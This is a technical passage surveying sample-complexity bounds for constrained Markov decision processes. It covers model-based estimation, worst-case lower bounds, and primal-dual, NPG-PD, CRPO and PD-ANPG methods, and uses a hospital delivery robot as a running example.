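Suppose A's true cost is 0.50, but the learner estimates it at 0.52. To bring the estimated average down to the limit of 0.50, the learner plays B one time in six, so an error of 0.02 in cost reduces its reward by 0.17. If A's true cost is instead 0.52 and the learner estimates it at 0.50, the learner always plays A and exceeds the limit by 0.02.

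Under relaxed feasibility with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the learner can handle both errors by loosening the limit slightly. If its estimates are accurate to within 0.025, it can use a limit of 0.525. It will then always play A if A's true cost is within the original limit, and the true cost of whatever it plays is at most 0.55.

Under strict feasibility, the learner must tighten the limit. With a safety margin of $\Delta$, it must play B with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ even if its estimates are perfect, and each play of B loses one unit of reward. To keep the loss to 0.05, the margin can be at most 0.005. The margin protects only against smaller errors, so the learner must estimate the costs to within 0.005. This is ten times more precise than 0.05 and takes about 100 times as much data.

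### From samples to a policy

In a problem with many steps, most of the uncertainty about a policy's cost comes from not knowing where its actions lead. Vaswani and colleagues therefore treat the reward and cost of each single step as known and only the transition probabilities as unknown. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. For every state-action pair, request $N$ next states from the simulator, and use the share that landed in $s'$ as the estimate of $P(s'\mid s,a)$.
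2. Add a random number between 0 and a small $\omega$ to every reward.
3. Replace the limit $b$ with $b'$, which is slightly higher for relaxed feasibility and slightly lower for strict feasibility.
4. Run the primal-dual loop on the estimated CMDP. In each round, compute the best policy for the current price, update $\lambda$, and round it to the nearest point on the grid $0,\varepsilon_1,2\varepsilon_1,\dots,U$.
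5. Return the mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

The relaxed version sets $b'=b+\tfrac38\varepsilon$. Without this loosening, the algorithm might rule out the truly best policy $\pi^*$, whose estimated cost can come out above $b$ even though its true cost does not. The loop may overshoot $b'$ by $\tfrac14\varepsilon$, and the estimated cost of the returned policy may be too low by $\tfrac38\varepsilon$. Its true cost is then at most

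$$b+\tfrac38\varepsilon+\tfrac14\varepsilon+\tfrac38\varepsilon=b+\varepsilon.$$

The loss of reward has four parts, each at most $\tfrac14\varepsilon$. One comes from the random additions, one from the unfinished optimisation, and two from the errors in the estimated reward values of $\pi^*$ and the returned policy.

The strict version sets $b'=b-\Delta$, runs the loop until it overshoots by at most $\Delta/5$, and requires cost estimates accurate to within $4\Delta/5$. The same sum now gives

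$$b-\Delta+\tfrac15\Delta+\tfrac45\Delta=b,$$

so the returned policy stays within the true limit. The loss of reward gains a fifth part, $2\Delta\lambda^*$. The best policy can appear to cost as much as $b+\Delta$, while the algorithm keeps to $b-\Delta$, and each unit of that difference is worth at most $\lambda^*$ in reward.

In the example with actions A and B, $\lambda^*$ is 10, which is $1/\zeta$. With many steps, a policy can collect up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in reward, and the proof guarantees only that $\lambda^*$ is at most about $2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. The margin $\Delta$ therefore has to be a small fraction of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ to keep $2\Delta\lambda^*$ below a fraction of $\varepsilon$.

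The relaxed version does not depend on $\zeta$, although its loop also needs a ceiling on $\lambda$. Because the limit is loosened to $b'$, some policy has a true cost $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ below $b'$ even if $\zeta=0$, and this slack is enough to set a ceiling of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. A high ceiling requires many more rounds but hardly any more data.

### Judging a policy on the data that produced it

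Both versions need the estimated values of the returned policy to be close to its true values. For a policy fixed before any sampling, standard inequalities bound the error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where $C$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The returned policy depends on the samples, so these inequalities do not apply to it directly.

One remedy is to require accurate estimates for every policy at once. There are $A^S$ deterministic policies, and making it unlikely that any of them has a large error multiplies $N$ by roughly the logarithm of that number, $S\log A$. The total number of samples then grows as $S^2A$.

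Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra factor of $S$ with a technique from earlier work on unconstrained problems. For each state-action pair $(s,a)$, the proof constructs a copy of the estimated model in which action $a$ always leads from $s$ back to $s$ and gives a fixed reward $u$. The samples drawn at $(s,a)$ have no effect on this copy. For the right value of $u$, the copy has the same optimal policy as the full estimated model. That value depends on the samples at $(s,a)$, so the proof considers a finely spaced list of possible values. If the nearest value on the list also gives the same policy, the learned policy belongs to a limited set that does not depend on those samples, and the standard inequalities then cover every policy in the set.

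This fails if two actions are nearly tied, because a tiny change in $u$ could then change the policy. Such ties are expected in a CMDP. For example, the hospital robot's two routes have the same score at the optimal price, and the loop keeps pushing the price towards that value. The random additions to the rewards break such ties, so at any given price, the best action in each state almost certainly beats the others by some small gap.

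That gap has to exist at every value of $\lambda$ the algorithm uses. If $\lambda$ could take any value, some value would produce a tie whatever the random additions were. The algorithm therefore rounds $\lambda$ to a grid, which leaves a finite number of values to check. The gap is tiny and the grid has many points, but the number of samples depends only logarithmically on both.

### The two bounds

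What remains is to set $N$ so that the error is small enough. Relaxed feasibility needs an error of order $\varepsilon$, and strict feasibility needs one of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. Solving for $N$ and multiplying by the number of pairs gives, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for relaxed feasibility},\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ for strict feasibility}.$$

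The factor $SA$, which is missing from dimension-free iteration counts, appears here because the algorithm has to sample every pair.

With $\gamma=0.9$, 100 state-action pairs, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$, the formulas give about $4\times10^5$ transitions for relaxed feasibility and $4\times10^7$ for strict feasibility. The strict bound is larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the slack as a share of the whole range of values. Here the slack is a tenth of the range, so strict feasibility takes 100 times as many transitions. If the slack were a hundredth of the range, it would take 10,000 times as many. If the slack were the whole range, the limit would exclude no policy and the two bounds would coincide.

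These figures leave out the proof's large constants and its logarithms. With 20 states, five actions and $\delta=0.05$, including them raises the relaxed figure to around $10^{11}$ transitions and the strict one to more than $10^{16}$. A real learner may need far fewer, because these amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary. The formulas show how the requirement changes with $\varepsilon$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$, but a hospital could not use them to decide how long to run its simulator.

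The strict version also needs an estimate of the slack $\zeta$. Vaswani and colleagues start with an error tolerance equal to the full range of values and draw enough samples to estimate the lowest achievable cost to within that tolerance. They halve the tolerance and repeat until the estimated slack is at least nine times the tolerance. This takes on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples, or $10^5$ in the numerical example with constants dropped, so it adds little to the total. But if the true slack is zero, the procedure is not guaranteed to stop.

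### Why strict feasibility cannot be cheaper

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the strict bound by more than constants and logarithms in the worst case. Any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility with probability at least $1-\delta$ on every CMDP needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples on some of them. The theorem covers small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and discount factors close to 1.

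They first explain the required accuracy with two actions. One earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ and costs $\zeta$ more than the limit, and the other earns nothing and costs $\zeta$ less. The best policy plays each half the time. Suppose everything is known exactly except that the estimated cost of the second action is too high by $\varepsilon'$. The learner then has to play the second action slightly more often, and it loses about $\varepsilon'/(4(1-\gamma)\zeta)$ in reward. To keep the loss to about $\varepsilon$, it has to know the cost to within about

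$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta.$$

The full proof hides such a difference among $SA$ state-action pairs. An agent starts at the root of a tree whose branches lead to $S+1$ sites. At each site it can take a job, which earns a reward of 1 per step until the job ends at random, or rest, which earns nothing but adds little toward the limit. Taking the job every time would exceed the limit, so the agent has to mix work with rest. Every site except the first offers $A$ ways to do the job.

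In the base version of the problem, the job at the first site lasts slightly longer on average than the others, which all have the same average length. In each of the $SA$ alternative versions, one way of doing the job at one site lasts slightly longer still. These differences change the value of a job by only about $\varepsilon'$. Without a cost limit, a learner could usually ignore them, because $\varepsilon'$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$ when the slack is a small share of the range.

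With a limit, the longest job matters more because its total cost is also slightly lower, again by about $\varepsilon'$, so an agent that takes it can work a little more and rest a little less. This raises the best achievable reward by about $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, which equals $\varepsilon$, so a learner that overlooks the longest job is not $\varepsilon$-optimal.

Finding that job takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon'^2)$ samples of its state-action pair. With fewer samples, data from the alternative version look much like data from the base version. A learner that is usually right about the base version would then give the same answer for the alternative, where it is wrong, with probability greater than $\delta$. Any of the $SA$ pairs could be the special one, so the learner must sample each of them this many times. Substituting $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$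 gives the lower bound.

For relaxed feasibility, a matching lower bound follows from earlier work showing that ordinary MDPs can need $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, because an ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose limit every policy meets. In the worst case, a cost limit that a policy may exceed by $\varepsilon$ therefore requires almost no extra data, while a limit that it may not exceed at all can require many times more. Both results assume a simulator, but Liu, Li and Yang have since proved matching bounds for agents that learn by acting.

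### Bounds measured on different scales

Some published bounds appear to beat the lower bound. For strict feasibility, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, give $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, in which $1-\gamma$ is only squared. At $\gamma=0.9$, $SA=100$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$, this formula gives 40,000 transitions, compared with 40 million from the formula of Vaswani and colleagues.

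The apparent advantage comes from the units. Bai and colleagues multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that they lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, an error of 0.5 on a range of 0 to 10 becomes 0.05, and a slack of 1 becomes 0.1. With these numbers, their formula gives $4\times10^8$ transitions, ten times more than that of Vaswani and colleagues. In symbols, replacing $\varepsilon$ with $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ with $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ turns their bound into

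$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Changing the scale of the values alters the strict bound by four powers of $1-\gamma$, because it contains both $\varepsilon^2$ and $\zeta^2$, and alters a relaxed bound without $\zeta$ by two. Comparing two papers therefore requires first checking the range of values in each. If a bound for strict feasibility is still below the lower bound after conversion, it must depend on an extra assumption about the problem.

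### Earlier and later bounds

Before 2022, the best bound for methods that estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them grew as $S^2A$. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) proved it for episodes of $H$ steps in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, and a version for discounted problems followed in 2021. They were concerned that an estimated CMDP may have no solution, because every policy can appear to exceed the limit even when some do not. Their algorithm therefore allows any transition probabilities consistent with the samples, and uses an extended linear program to choose the policy and probabilities together to maximise reward while meeting the limit.

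If the true probabilities are in that set, which is very likely, the program has a solution. But the chosen policy may meet the limit only under unusually favourable probabilities, and the theorem guarantees only relaxed feasibility. It also requires a small $\varepsilon$, below about 0.16 with 20 states and ten steps, whereas Vaswani and colleagues allow any $\varepsilon$ up to the full range of values. Their bound is also about 20 times smaller in a problem with 20 states.

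The improvement depends on the particular primal-dual loop that Vaswani and colleagues use. For an arbitrary planner run on estimated transition probabilities, such as a linear-programming package, they proved only the $S^2A$ bound, and only for relaxed feasibility. They left open whether a better analysis would remove the extra factor.

Three papers from 2025 extend their results. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, allow $K$ cost limits. Liu, Yang and Vaswani use $d$ linear features instead of a table of states. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study long-run averages instead of discounted sums. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

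| Setting | Source | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of $H$ steps | HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | no bound |
| Discounted, one limit | Vaswani and colleagues | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Discounted, $K$ limits | Buckley and colleagues | $K\,SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $K^3SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
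| Discounted, $d$ features | Liu, Yang and Vaswani | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Long-run average | Wei and colleagues | $SA(B+h)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+h)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

With $K$ limits, $\zeta$ is the largest slack that a single policy can have on all of them at once. The strict bound of Buckley and colleagues grows as $K^3$, so ten limits raise it a thousandfold, which is probably more than necessary. They attribute the $K^3$ to their grid of Lagrange multipliers, which needs a separate multiplier for each limit, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with $K$. They suggest that the bound could be improved, because the strict bound of Bai and colleagues grows only in proportion to $K$. The relaxed bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of $K$. The same transitions can be used to estimate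 every cost, so a hospital that limits noise as well as collisions needs no separate data about where the robot goes.

Linear features can save far more data in large problems, since neither $S$ nor $A$ appears in the bound. The robot with half a million state-action pairs might need only 50 features. At $\gamma=0.9$, the relaxed formula then gives a sample count about a twentieth of what the table of states requires. The algorithm samples roughly $d$ pairs whose features together represent all the others.

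Liu, Yang and Vaswani also show that, for any solver and evaluator with errors of at most $f$, tightening the limit by $4f$ to achieve strict feasibility raises the bound on the loss of reward from $4f$ to $16f/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=1$, the new bound is 40 times larger. Applied to an ordinary table of states, their method achieves the same two bounds as Vaswani and colleagues without building a table of estimated transition probabilities.

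Long-run averages suit a robot that will work for years, because a discount would make next year's collisions count for almost nothing. Two quantities replace the effective horizon in the bound. The first, $h$, bounds how much the starting state can affect a policy's total reward or cost, beyond its long-run average. The second, $B$, bounds the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The learner needs to know limits on both in advance.

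Wei and colleagues solve a discounted problem with $\gamma$ so close to 1 that discounted and average values nearly agree. For relaxed feasibility, they set $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(16(B+h))$. With this $\gamma$, the earlier discounted bound would give $SA(B+h)/\varepsilon^3$ after converting the scale. They remove one factor of $1/\varepsilon$ by assuming that the random variation in value from step to step is limited under every deterministic policy. The part of their lower bound containing $h$ applies to any algorithm, but the part containing $B$ applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. An algorithm that concentrated on the most informative pairs might need fewer samples.

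### Problems easier than the worst case

The hard problems in the lower bound change with $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is halved, the proof halves the difference between the jobs. A real problem stays the same whatever $\varepsilon$ the user chooses. Suppose the example with actions A and B had a third action, C, with reward 0.2 and cost 0.45. An even mixture of A and B has the same cost and a reward of 0.5, so C is never worth playing. The learner needs some data to find this out, but the amount does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

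Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, turn this observation into a bound. The policies that satisfy the linear program form a many-sided solid, and at least one of its corners is optimal. Jiang and Ye measure how easy a problem is by the gap $g$ between the optimal corner and the suboptimal ones. Their algorithm first works out which state-action pairs an optimal corner uses and which limits are binding there. It then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which it does repeatedly as new samples arrive, adjusting the remaining cost budget each time and averaging the solutions. The number of samples grows as $1/(g\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms, rather than as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

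The robot example shows how $1/\varepsilon$ is possible. Once the hospital knows that the best policy mixes the lobby and the corridor, it only has to estimate the right share of each. An estimate from $n$ shifts is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, but it is too high about as often as too low, so most of the error cancels when averaged over many possible datasets, leaving an error of order $1/n$.

That cancellation is a serious limitation for safety. Distinguishing a lobby that averages 0.50 collisions a shift from one that averages 0.52 takes on the order of $1/0.02^2$ shifts, even if the hospital already knows that it should mix the two routes. So when costs have to be estimated, a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ can hold only on average over datasets, not with high probability, and in that average a hospital that exceeds the limit is offset by one that stays well below it. The guarantee also allows a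 violation of up to $\varepsilon$.

The other factors in the bound are large as well. Without any cost limits, it is

$$\frac{S^4A}{(1-\gamma)^4g\,\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithms. With 20 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $g=1$, this is smaller than the worst-case bound for ordinary MDPs only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00001. With cost limits, the bound also depends on how sensitive the linear equations are to small errors in the estimated probabilities and costs.

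## Proofs for policy-gradient methods with estimated values

In every round, the exact version of NPG-PD uses the advantage of each action to update the policy, and the policy's expected cost to update the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Ding and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates both quantities from rollouts.

### Estimating a value from runs of random length

A discounted value is a sum over infinitely many steps, but a rollout has to stop somewhere. In the sampled version of NPG-PD, each rollout ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, and the algorithm adds up the costs without discounting them. A rollout reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so a cost at step $t$ gets the same weight as in the discounted value. If $L$ is the random number of steps,

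$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=V_c^\pi .$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero. At $\gamma=0.9$ a rollout lasts ten steps on average.

A single rollout gives a very noisy estimate, though. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of exactly 0.05 on every step, so that $V_c=0.5$. One rollout in ten stops after the first step and gives an estimate of 0.05. About one in eight lasts more than 20 steps and gives an estimate above 1. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.47, almost as large as $V_c$, even though only the length of the rollout is random.

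Estimating an advantage takes three rollouts:

1. Start from a state-action pair drawn from a fixed distribution $\nu_0$ and follow the policy until the rollout stops. Call the last pair $(s,a)$.
2. Start again from $s$, take action $a$, and follow the policy until this rollout stops. Its total cost estimates the value of taking $a$ in $s$.
3. Return to $s$, let the policy choose the action, and run until the rollout stops. Its total cost estimates the value of $s$.

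The second total minus the third estimates the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, and the rewards from the same rollouts give the reward advantage. A simulator can return to $s$ by restoring a saved state. A robot in a real lobby can't return to $s$ by driving back to the same spot, because the visitors will have moved.

### How the errors enter the two updates

The update of $\lambda$ works as before, except that it uses an estimate of the policy's cost from one more rollout, which starts where the task starts. The step size $\eta_2$ is $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.01, so an estimate that is 0.47 too high adds only 0.0047 to $\lambda$. Later errors in the other direction mostly cancel this, so one rollout per round is enough.

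The policy update needs much more data. If there are too many states for a table, the policy has a limited number of parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm looks for a direction $w$ in which to change them. The best direction raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, as closely as the parameters allow. Finding it is a least-squares regression:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(s,a)-w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big].$$

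The algorithm solves this once for reward and once for cost, using $K$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with new rollouts at each step. It then combines the two answers as $w=w_r-\lambda w_c$, which multiplies any error in the cost direction $w_c$ by $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ can be as high as $2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that limit is 20 for a slack of $\zeta=1$ and 200 for a slack of $\zeta=0.1$.

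The bounds on the reward gap and on the violation both have the form

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt T}+C'\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big).$$

The first term comes from stopping after $T$ updates, and the last from using only $K$ rounds of rollouts per update. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the approximation error, which is zero if the policy class is rich enough. Reducing the other two terms to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts each, or about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rollouts in total.

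| $\varepsilon$ | Updates | Rollouts per update | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | $10^4$ |
| 0.01 | $10^4$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |

The table omits large constants. $C$ contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, or 100,000 at $\gamma=0.9$, and the number of updates grows with $C^2$. $C'$ depends on the size of the problem. For a tabular softmax policy, it grows as the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair shrinks. That frequency cannot exceed $1/(SA)$, so the number of rollouts per update grows at least in proportion to $SA$, even though the theorem for exact values contains neither $S$ nor $A$.

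An earlier analysis of the same method, from 2020, needed $1/\varepsilon^6$ rollouts, or $10^{12}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, point out that the earlier analysis's bound on the violation fell only as $1/T^{1/4}$ after $T$ updates when the policy was not a table. Reducing that bound to $\varepsilon$ takes $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, which would give the total of $1/\varepsilon^6$ if each update used $1/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts.

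The 2020 result also required the value estimates to stay below a fixed limit, which rollouts of random length do not guarantee. At $\gamma=0.9$, no true value exceeds 10, but about one rollout in a hundred lasts more than 44 steps, and at a cost of 1 per step it totals more than 44. The 2023 proof uses a form of stochastic gradient descent that only requires the average squared size of the gradient estimates to be finite. Ding and colleagues credit this change with reducing the sample bound to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

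### Counting only the errors that do not cancel

*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reduces the number of transitions required to about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Its method, PD-ANPG, still makes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, but each update needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ regression steps instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

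Much of the error in $w$ is random and cancels over many rounds, but the earlier proof adds up the size of the error in every round, as if all the errors pushed the policy in the same wrong direction. Mondal and Aggarwal separate the bias, the average error over all possible rollouts, from the random scatter around it. Their bound includes the bias in full, but includes the scatter only as its square multiplied by the step size.

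Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the scatter has size 1. The earlier proof would need about 10,000 rollouts per update to average the scatter down to 0.01. In the new proof, with 10,000 updates and a step size of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, the scatter contributes about $0.01\times1^2=0.01$ without any averaging.

The bias shrinks quickly because the regression steps are linear in $w$. Averaged over all possible rollouts, they follow the same path as regression with exact gradients, where the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If each step halved the error, seven steps would bring it below 1% of its initial size.

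Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradient estimates as well as the latest one, which can shorten the regression when some directions are much harder to fit than others. Ordinary gradient descent with exact gradients also removes a constant share of the error per step on such a problem, so momentum probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Mondal and Aggarwal note that their method would need $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples with the older way of counting errors.

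Their full bound, leaving out logarithms, is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound of $1/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^2)$ samples is the product of $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ updates and an average rollout length of $1/(1-\gamma)$. It matches the lower bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$, but not on $\gamma$. The paper compares it with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ and applies to strict feasibility. The paper's theorem allows a violation of $\varepsilon$, and the known lower bound for that case grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the gap is therefore a factor of 10,000 rather than 100.

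The theorem also makes two assumptions about the policy class. The first is that the log-probabilities of actions change smoothly and at a limited rate as the parameters change, which holds for neural networks with bounded weights. The second, Fisher non-degeneracy, is harder to satisfy. It requires every change in the parameters to change the policy's behaviour by at least some minimum amount.

A softmax table fails this test, because adding 1 to all the parameters of a state leaves its action probabilities unchanged. Each parameter also has less effect as the policy becomes more decisive. If a robot chooses between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the relevant quantity is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an even split but only about 0.0001 when $p=0.9999$. A safe robot should almost never choose to drive towards the stairs, so this assumption is least plausible for the behaviour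 that matters most. Ding and colleagues use a similar assumption. Without it, they expect the regression error to fall only as $1/K^{1/4}$, which would raise their total back to $1/\varepsilon^6$.

The two papers also measure violations differently. Mondal and Aggarwal bound the average violation over all training runs, so a run that ends below the limit offsets one that ends above it. Suppose half of all runs produced a hospital robot that always took the lobby, and half produced one that always took the corridor. The robots would average 8 parcels and 0.3 collisions per shift, which is exactly the limit. The average violation and loss of reward would both be zero, even though half the robots averaged 0.5 collisions. Ding and colleagues define their target as the expected excess over the limit, counting a run below the limit as zero. In this example, that excess is 0.1 collisions per shift.

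### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, has no Lagrange multiplier. In each round, it does the following:

1. Train critics for reward and cost under the current policy. They learn by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
2. Use the cost critic to estimate the policy's cost value, $\hat V_c$.
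3. If $\hat V_c\le b+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a tolerance, add the policy to a list of candidates and take one step to increase the reward.
4. Otherwise, take one step to reduce the cost, without regard to reward.

At the end, it returns a candidate chosen at random. With several limits, it reduces any one of the costs that are too high.

CRPO reacts to a violation immediately. In a primal-dual method, $\lambda$ may have to rise for several rounds before the policy starts reducing the cost, and it may take just as long to fall once the policy is within the limit. In two simulated control tasks with two limits each, Xu and colleagues found that CRPO kept costs close to the limits, while a primal-dual method with a tuned step size tended to overshoot or undershoot them.

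If the estimated cost is never off by more than $e$, every candidate has a true cost of at most $b+\beta+e$. For example, with a limit $b$ of 0.3 collisions, a tolerance $\beta$ of 0.05 and an error bound $e$ of 0.04, the returned policy averages at most 0.39 collisions. A smaller tolerance would tighten this bound but could stop the algorithm from making progress.

The algorithm takes a step to reduce cost only if the estimated cost exceeds $b+\beta$, which means the true cost exceeds $b+\beta-e$. If $\beta$ is larger than $e$, the true cost is therefore over the limit $b$. The best permitted policy $\pi^*$ costs less, and a small enough step to reduce cost brings the current policy closer to $\pi^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. As in the proof for NPG-PD, the starting distance is bounded, so the algorithm cannot keep taking such steps indefinitely. Xu and colleagues show that it collects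 either many candidates or candidates that are, on average, at least as good as $\pi^*$. If $\beta$ were smaller than $e$, the algorithm could use many rounds to reduce the cost of policies already within the limit.

The consequences of a wrong switch depend on its direction. If the robot averages 0.28 collisions but the critic's estimate is 0.36, the algorithm reduces cost unnecessarily and leaves a permitted policy off the list, wasting a round and some reward. If the robot averages 0.42 but the estimate is 0.34, the algorithm raises the reward, probably raising the cost further, and adds a forbidden policy to the list. It may then return that policy even if every later estimate is correct.

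Random noise affects CRPO more than it affects the update of $\lambda$. An error of 0.01 barely changes $\lambda$, but near the threshold it can reverse an entire CRPO update. A persistent error harms both methods similarly. If the estimates are always 0.1 too low, CRPO accepts policies that average up to 0.45 collisions.

For a table of states, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward gap and the violation are both of order

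$$\frac{\sqrt{SA}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

The guarantees average only over the random choice of a candidate, not over training runs, so good runs do not offset bad ones. Training takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the critics need roughly that many learning steps in each round, so the total again grows as about $1/\varepsilon^4$.

### When more data stops helping

With a restricted class of functions, the bounds no longer shrink to zero. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the average squared error of the regression after it has found the best fit that unlimited data would give. For smooth policy classes in general, Ding and colleagues prove that approximation error adds up to

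$$\frac{1+2/\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}\ \text{ to the reward gap},\qquad \frac{2+\zeta}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}\ \text{ to the violation}.$$

If $\gamma=0.9$, $\zeta=1$ and the typical error of the fit is 0.01, these amounts are 3 and 0.3, on a scale where values range from 0 to 10. The policy is then guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon+3$ of the best reward and at most $\varepsilon+0.3$ over the limit, rather than within $\varepsilon$ on both. The actual losses may be smaller, but collecting more rollouts does not reduce the 3 or the 0.3 in the guarantee.

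For the proof to hold, the fit must also be accurate in the states that $\pi^*$ visits, but the algorithm fits its regression to states that the current policy visits. Suppose lobby trips average 0.1 collisions at quiet times and 0.9 at busy times, and the robot's model has no input for the time of day. If the robot makes half its lobby trips at busy times, the best fit is 0.5 for every trip. A policy that waits for more parcels before setting out might make four-fifths of its lobby trips at busy times, which would raise the true average to 0.74. The estimate would stay at 0.5 however much data the hospital gathered under the old policy.

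Users cannot measure $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ directly because they do not know $\pi^*$. Ding and colleagues write that it can be made small in practice, and Mondal and Aggarwal write that it is negligible for a sufficiently rich neural network. Both claims are assumptions about the user's problem, and the theorems include no way to check them.

The bound for PD-ANPG adds $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ to the reward gap and $(1-\gamma)\zeta\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ to the violation. These floors look much lower than those for NPG-PD, mostly because Mondal and Aggarwal define $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ differently. They measure the error after combining reward and cost at the current $\lambda$ and dividing by $1-\gamma$. If the separate fits for reward and cost are each off by 0.01 and $\lambda$ is at its ceiling of 20, their $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ can be as high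 as $21\times0.01/0.1=2.1$. At that value, the floors are 2.1 for the reward gap and 0.21 for the violation, similar to those for NPG-PD.

For CRPO with neural networks, the floor falls as the networks get wider. With $m$ neurons in the hidden layer, it is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}},$$

so halving it takes 256 times as many neurons. At $\gamma=0.9$, leaving out constants and logarithms, a million neurons give a floor of 56, which is more than five times the whole range of values. The theorem shows that the error eventually vanishes, but it does not give a useful limit on the violation for networks of ordinary size.

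Approximation error is also easier to notice in NPG-PD than in CRPO. NPG-PD updates $\lambda$ using the total cost of rollouts, so if the policy keeps exceeding the limit, the rollout costs also exceed it on average and $\lambda$ rises towards its maximum. CRPO uses the critic's estimate to check whether the policy is over the limit, so a violation can go undetected if the critic cannot represent the true cost.

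### Using a margin to achieve zero violation

In 2023, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal published a conservative version of sampled NPG-PD that tightens the limit by a safety margin $\Delta$. For the hospital robot, a margin of 0.05 lowers the limit from 0.3 to 0.25 collisions. This reduces the best lobby share from 50% to 37.5% and deliveries from 8 to 7.5 parcels per shift.

The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, as it does for ordinary NPG-PD. Mondal and Aggarwal give the full bound as $1/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4)$. The published version had $(1-\gamma)^6$, which they corrected in 2024 after finding an error. At $\gamma=0.9$, the correction makes the bound a hundred times larger.

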